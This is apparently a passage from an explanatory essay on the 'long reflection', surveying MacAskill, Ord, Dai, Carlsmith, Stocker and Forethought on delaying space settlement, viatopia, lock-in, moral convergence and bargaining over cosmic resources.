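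Free migration between many different societies, which MacAskill wants, might be another way to keep testing ideas, but Larks doubts that the test would be fair. A pleasant society that raised no children could attract people from societies that did, and would look like the best of them even though it couldn't exist without the others. MacAskill has also suggested international rules to stop any country from becoming populous enough to dominate the rest. Those rules might force the most attractive countries to turn migrants away, and then nobody could tell how many people wanted to live there. Diversity would also make the space ban harder to maintain, because each additional independent society might decide to leave.

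### Who would decide, and when it would end

Ord doesn't want a formal structure for the thinking. In his exchange with Dai, he says that moral progress over the last three thousand years came from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and that attempts to formalise it could get people stuck. Goldstein and Salib wonder what would be new about this, since liberal societies already reflect all the time. The restraint on irreversible choices seems to be new. People can debate the good life without a constitution, but a ban on leaving the solar system requires someone with the authority to grant exceptions and eventually lift it.

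*For A Deep Reflection* argues for keeping this decision away from private companies and settlers acting without a plan, because people could otherwise miss the best futures, some of which might involve very strange kinds of digital minds. It also argues that anyone who doesn't favour more reflection should probably favour less, because today's amount is unlikely to be exactly right. But someone could reasonably think that the benefits and drawbacks of a little more reflection roughly balance.

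If AI did most of the reflecting, as the essay suggests it could, somebody would have to decide what to do with its conclusions. Goldstein and Salib see two options. People could be required to obey the AI system, which would be illiberal, or the system could publish its arguments and try to persuade them, in which case strange conclusions might have little effect. The second option is much safer, but the reflection would then last until people made up their minds, however fast the AI worked.

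A long reflection has no obvious stopping point, and a fixed date would be arbitrary. One suggestion on the forum is to continue for as long as people are still changing their minds in response to arguments, and to agree in advance on how to divide up space if they never reach a consensus. Agreeing on a division in advance is sensible, because lasting disagreement may well be the most likely outcome. The test for when to stop is weaker, because the reflection would count as complete in the static world that Hanson fears, where people would have stopped changing their minds out of habit. A reader of Forethought's newsletter would prefer society to give only provisional answers, even after eons. People would then at some point have to settle the stars based on a provisional answer or never settle them.

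### Choices that may not wait

Ord's strategy begins with existential security, but MacAskill expects AI to force some of the decisions much earlier. He thinks advanced AI will more likely than not lead to explosive technical and industrial growth, during which governments would have to decide who owns resources in space and what rights AI systems have. His rough guess is that a third of the uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be, measured as variance, will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

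A short period of control may be enough to start the process. A world government might secure its power for 10 years, use them to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". After ten steps, the government would have lasted 10,230 years. With a 90% chance of success at each step, it would have only a 35% chance of lasting that long, so its hold on power would have to become more secure over time. With a 99% chance at each step, its overall chance would be 90%.

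In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) proposes using the same process for a better purpose. The country leading in AI could pause its most advanced work for a month, which it might manage alone without losing its lead, and then decide whether it needed another. Once safe human-level AI existed, the leading country could invite every other country to a convention that had a month to write a constitution. The delegates could adopt it for a year and then renegotiate it. The reflection would last only as long as people kept finding it useful, whether for months or thousands of years.

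One reader pointed out that opponents would see this as a slippery slope, since MacAskill openly hopes a short pause might grow into a long one. Another noted that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the last, is also a gradual slide into lock-in. The series would avoid this only if delegates at each renewal were really free to refuse, which is hard to guarantee when the country that called the convention also has the most powerful AI.

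MacAskill now presents the long reflection as one possible version of a broader goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a future close to the best one, whatever that turns out to be. He compares reaching it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where they are going. His provisional list of requirements includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. The list also includes keeping many futures possible. A temporary limit on space settlement would fit that requirement, but a viatopia wouldn't have to stop and think for centuries.

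The formal definition of viatopia requires an expected value of at least half that of the best feasible future. Goldstein and Salib object that this threshold could favour a coup. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people could seize power, with a 20% chance of reaching 50% of the best possible value and an 80% chance of achieving nothing, while democracy would certainly reach 45%. The coup's expected value is 10%, less than a quarter of democracy's, but only the coup has any chance of producing a viatopia. They aren't sure which option MacAskill's view recommends. He could easily answer that people should maximise expected value and treat the threshold as a description, but it would then do little to guide their decisions.

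### The Long Self-Correction

Dai thinks that the ideas of an AI pause and a long reflection both misdescribe the problem. A pause doesn't specify what people should do with the time, and a long reflection suggests that humans mainly need longer to think. Dai believes that humans are too flawed to build, supervise or set goals for very powerful AI. They are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise it, they care a great deal about status but seldom admit this when they plan for the future, and flattery or a plausible ideology can easily mislead them. Dai calls fixing these flaws a "Long Self-Correction" and doesn't promise that it would succeed.

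| | AI pause | Long reflection | Long Self-Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lack | Time to make AI safe | Knowledge of what is valuable | The competence to find out and to act on it |
| What waits | Advanced AI | Radical choices, including superintelligence and settling the galaxy | Superintelligence and other extremely powerful technologies |
| Existential security | The pause may help to reach it | Comes first | Comes only when the correction is largely finished |
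| When it ends | When AI is safe enough, on which advocates differ | When people are confident enough of the direction | When people have overcome their flaws, if they ever do |

A commenter defended the vagueness of the term "AI pause" because people with very different plans for making AI safe all need time to carry them out. Dai largely agreed and didn't want to replace the term where it fits. Ord sees the Long Self-Correction as a useful account of what would have to happen during a long reflection, and supports both. He confirmed that he had always meant the reflection to come before superintelligence. In the meantime, people would use narrower and safer tools; his examples are Wikipedia and software that checks mathematical proofs.

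Dai and Ord still disagree about the order. Dai thinks that flawed people could ruin the process by drifting into mistaken values or by ending it early out of overconfidence, so nobody would be secure until most of the correction was done. Ord would deal with current dangers first. He expects the later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, though he admits that these traps make his sequence of stages a simplification. Whether he is right depends partly on enforcement, because a ship could leave within hours, while bad philosophical ideas may take generations to do damage.

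Dai mentions only in passing that people are also bad at cooperating on a large scale. Another commenter thought this was the main obstacle, because both a Long Self-Correction and the space ban would need such cooperation from the start. A third asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe. Someone suggested building a mathematical model of how far technology had advanced ahead of politics, testing it against history, and waiting until it predicted stability. The questioner took this to mean "never" and called the idea a non-starter.

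## Whether reflection would lead to better values

The case for waiting assumes that people who think for longer will choose better. This requires that there is a correct answer about what is valuable, that reflection brings people closer to it, and that they act on what they learn. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) similarly ask how far future decision-makers would avoid major moral mistakes and want to bring about good outcomes.

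Doubts about these assumptions quickly weaken the case for waiting. In the earlier example, reflection raised the chance of the right choice from 60% to 80%, so waiting was worthwhile if more than 75% of the value survived. Suppose a correct answer exists, but there is only a 50% chance that reflection tends towards it and, independently, a 50% chance that people would act on it. If either fails, the chance of the right choice stays at 60%. Overall, waiting raises the chance only to 65%, so more than 92% of the value has to survive. For a 10,000-year wait, the existential risk would have to stay below about 1 in 1,250 per century, instead of 1 in 350.

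### Whether there is a correct answer

Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and anti-realists deny this. In an interview that MichaelA quotes, MacAskill said he hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct view, if there is one. If they didn't, he would be more doubtful that a correct view exists.

Agreement would be poor evidence for realism, though, because people also agree for practical reasons. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of the Mormon Church, which came under intense pressure from the American government to end polygamy. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

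An anti-realist who thinks that nothing is better than anything else has no reason to wait or to hurry, so that view doesn't affect the decision. Subjectivists think that things have value relative to the people who care about them. On the simplest version, the better outcome is the one a person already prefers, and waiting could help only by correcting mistakes about facts. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) describes a subtler version, "idealizing subjectivism", which bases value on what an improved version of the person would want, for instance one who knew more. On this view, people can be badly wrong about their own values, so there is still a case for waiting even if there are no moral truths.

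Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* that several ways of life can each be worth choosing and still be incompatible. Athens gave its citizens a wide role in politics, while Sparta required military service and was ruled by a few. Neither was better, so more thought might never settle the choice between them. But both cities kept slaves, and someone who can't rank their constitutions can still be sure that slavery was wrong. On Berlin's view, reflection could rule out the worst futures, but people would have to choose among the rest some other way.

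### Whether philosophers need real situations

Stocker also doubts that moral philosophy is like pure mathematics, where more and cleverer people working for longer make more progress. MacAskill sees Aristotle's slave society as a source of error, but Stocker replies that a thinker's circumstances may produce insights as well as mistakes. Thucydides wanted his history of the Peloponnesian War to be "a possession for all time", but he could write it only because he lived in a particular place during that war.

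The people of a long reflection would also face Aristotle's problem. Stocker imagines that humanity reached safety by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AI systems. Philosophers whose comfortable lives resulted from this would have a strong motive to conclude that the systems didn't matter.

The point about real situations applies most strongly to a reflection in which people do little but debate. Ord doesn't propose that, but even in his version people would have no experience of the futures they were choosing between. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* compares this to a student who is sure that medicine is the right career, trains for more than ten years, and discovers in the first month of work that it isn't. The commenter suggests that humanity move forward a little, see what happens, and deliberate again. Settling the solar system before the stars would fit this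 approach, though people could learn only a limited amount from a few space colonies about life in a civilisation spanning billions of galaxies.

If moral understanding depends on new experience, it also has no obvious end. Stocker asks why people who enjoyed a collective philosophy project would want to stop.

### Dai's argument from philosophical difficulty

In Dai (2019), *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the worry is that a good long-term future depends on philosophical questions that humans find very hard. Dai lists five ways in which a world with advanced AI might still get them right:

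1. People solve the important problems first and program the answers into the AI.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in.
3. The AI learns to do philosophy from humans or from simulations of them.
4. Everyone stops technological progress after AI but before space settlement, and humans reflect for thousands or millions of years.
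5. AI systems obey their users, and enough of those users care about philosophy to keep a fair share of the universe until they have the answers.

Dai expects something to go wrong on each of these routes, because people cooperate badly, compete with one another and are easy to mislead. The long reflection is therefore one difficult plan among several, though Dai said the fourth and fifth routes had made the problem look slightly less hopeless.

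One commenter objected that a pretty good future may need much less philosophy than the best possible one. Another pointed out that physicists made quantum electrodynamics extremely precise without giving it a consistent mathematical foundation. Dai granted that humanity might get lucky in this way, but didn't want to rely on it, and thought it fairly likely that the hard questions would take at least a hundred years to answer.

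AI could speed up the work. Rohin Shah told Dai that AI might narrow the gap between technological and philosophical progress, since humans are only just capable of philosophy, which leaves more room to improve. He called these intuitions fragile. Dai answered that companies would spend more on technical ability because customers pay for it. Dai also wanted AI systems that could distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones. That ability matters more now that AI systems can out-persuade debate champions.

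### Different routes to different values

Two careful people might reach different values even if neither makes a mistake. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She now sees the book as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had enlightened her. It is therefore unclear whether the ideal version of her should have read it.

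There are three obvious ways to answer, and Carlsmith finds problems with all of them:

- She could defer to whatever she would value if she knew everything. But if facts alone can't tell her what to want now, more facts won't settle it either, and the order in which she learned them might change where she ended up.
- She could use whichever method of reflection she currently prefers. But she may be torn between several methods, and she would have no way to discover that she had picked a bad one.
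- She could use the method that her ideal self would choose. But she needs a method to work out who her ideal self is. Many methods would also approve of themselves afterwards, including brainwashing.

Carlsmith allows that different methods might still converge, or overlap enough. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to spend the universe's resources on torturing cats. He concludes that beyond such points of agreement, people partly have to create their values by choosing, and no hypothetical self can do this for them.

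Whether views converge makes a large difference to how long a wait is worth having. Forethought compares people today to walkers who started from the same spot and have each gone 10 metres. They are still close together, but they may not be after 100 miles. If each century of reflection moved every person's views one step in a random direction, the typical distance between two people after n centuries would be

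√(2n)

The distance is 1.4 steps after one century and 14 after a hundred. If reflection instead pulled everyone towards the same values, the distance would shrink. Nobody has data on which is closer to the truth. Reflection probably does some of both, first removing factual mistakes and contradictions, then letting people's values diverge. In that case most of the benefit would come early, and the argument for reflecting for a few centuries would be much stronger than the one for a million years.

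### What changed people's minds in the past

Ord sees the moral progress of the last three thousand years as a reason for optimism, especially since few people were free to think about morality for most of that time.

Forethought offers several explanations of this progress that have little to do with better reasoning. Liberal values may have spread because of who won the major wars. They may suit industrial economies, where free and educated workers produce more. Trade also rewards countries for getting along with their partners. Britain pressured many countries into giving up slavery, and Germany and Japan embraced democracy after losing the Second World War. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* adds that decent behaviour now requires less sacrifice, since a rich person today has far less use for slaves than a noble did in 1526.

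Pressure from Britain explains why other countries gave up slavery, but not why people in Britain wanted them to. Argument was probably part of the reason. It also helped groups who campaigned against their own mistreatment, but they also protested and went on strike, which gave their opponents reasons to listen.

The treatment of animals is a useful test of whether moral argument can change behaviour mostly on its own, because animals can't campaign for themselves. People have heard arguments against cruelty to animals for a long time, and some have made the sacrifice of giving up meat. But the arguments have changed very little behaviour overall. Factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900, killed more than 70 billion land animals a year by 2025.

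The record therefore modestly supports a reflection that includes politics and ordinary life, and only weakly supports one that relies on debate. It offers the least support on the choices that the reflection would postpone, because people who don't exist can't complain that nobody created them, and designers could make digital minds that never object to servitude.

Some changes may also have been for the worse. Forethought notes that, on the total view, the fall in family sizes may have been an enormous loss. If American women had continued to have at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people.

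### Whether people would act on the answer

If moral realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but perhaps less likely to want to act on them, because the truth might be very strange. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to learn what is wrong, as some avoid lectures about giving to charity. Externalists think that a person can hold the belief without any such motive, in which case humanity could discover the moral truth and ignore it.

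On an anti-realist view, people's considered values are closer to what they already want, so motivation is less of a problem. But people may still reject the advice of a wiser self. Forethought gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. After countless years of reflection, they might decide that their partner's interests matter no more than a stranger's. Few people would change their plans if they learned this.

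Wealth might help, since people who have everything they want for themselves can afford to be generous. There is little sign of this so far. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Some selfish wants also have no natural limit, such as wanting to own more galaxies than a rival.

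A long reflection would be of little use if most people didn't act on what they learned, unless the minority who did could influence everyone else.

### How narrow the target is

How much this matters depends on how many futures are nearly as good as the best one. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* argues that there are few, and that most achievable value lies in a narrow range of outcomes. Its companion summary treats the value of a future as the product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds and how they use resources in space. If there were ten factors, a number chosen for illustration, a civilisation that got nine exactly right and scored 5% on the last would achieve 5% of the possible value, while one that scored 80% on all ten would achieve 11%.

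Forethought calls a moral view "fussy" if few futures are close to the best on that view, and "easygoing" if many are. People with easygoing views have less to gain from waiting. On fussy views, more is at stake, but reflection is also less likely to succeed, because people who agree about most things could still miss nearly all of the value. For example, two utilitarians who both want to maximize happiness might disagree about which experiences, in which kinds of mind, are the happiest.

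MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people would converge on the right view and act on it, even in good conditions, though they give no probability. MacAskill has also estimated the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, as a share of what it could be. He put it below 1% when he wrote *What We Owe the Future*, later moved close to 10%, and then settled on 5–10%. These figures are averages over possible futures, not the chance that humanity will converge. They also don't imply that the future will probably be bad, since a future 5% as good as the best possible one could be far better than the present.

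### Bargaining instead of agreement

MacAskill and Moorhouse place more hope in trade between people who still disagree. In their example, one group wants a pleasant, fairly conventional utopia, and another holds the total view and wants as many flourishing lives as possible. The conventional group could take the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to the totalists.

An example with invented numbers shows why both groups would accept. Suppose the conventional group controls 90% of resources and would get 99% of what it wants from the Milky Way alone, while the totalists control 10% and value every galaxy equally. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

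| | Conventional group gets | Totalists get |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps its share of every galaxy | 90% of what it wants | 10% of what they want |
| They trade | 99% | Almost 100% |

Neither group has to persuade the other, but the terms depend on how much power each has. If the totalists controlled only 0.1%, the conventional group would already have 99.9% of what it wanted, so it would refuse this deal. It would insist on keeping at least 90% of the other galaxies, leaving the totalists with at most 10%, which is still 100 times what they had.

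The gains disappear if both groups value every galaxy equally and want to fill them with different things, because one group can gain a galaxy only if the other loses it. They could still benefit if the same resources can serve both goals. If one group values only bliss and the other only wisdom, an even split would give each 50% of the value it could get from all the resources. If they instead used all the resources to build a society 90% as blissful and 90% as wise as possible, each would get 90%. Forethought doubts that such combinations are common when both sides want something very specific. For example, people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than they have to offer an environmentalist.

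Threats are a more serious problem. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless those who do care hand over resources. If 1% of resources went into carrying out threats, and each unit of harm outweighed 100 units of good, the harm would cancel out all the good done with the other 99%. Forethought isn't sure that rival groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented this. Bargaining also fails if a few people hold all the power and none of them has the right values, or if a majority bans something that only a minority values.

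In 2018 MacAskill suggested dividing the universe equally among ten billion people, perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. Using Ord's figure for the number of galaxies within reach, each person would get two. MacAskill doubted that this was the best process, because if there is a correct answer, many of these people might miss it.

Forethought points out that people can satisfy many of their present wants cheaply, but once they are very rich, they may want ever more of whatever is left. If so, an agreement on how to share outer space would be easier to reach before a long reflection than after it, although the power and moral mistakes of the people who signed it would shape its terms.
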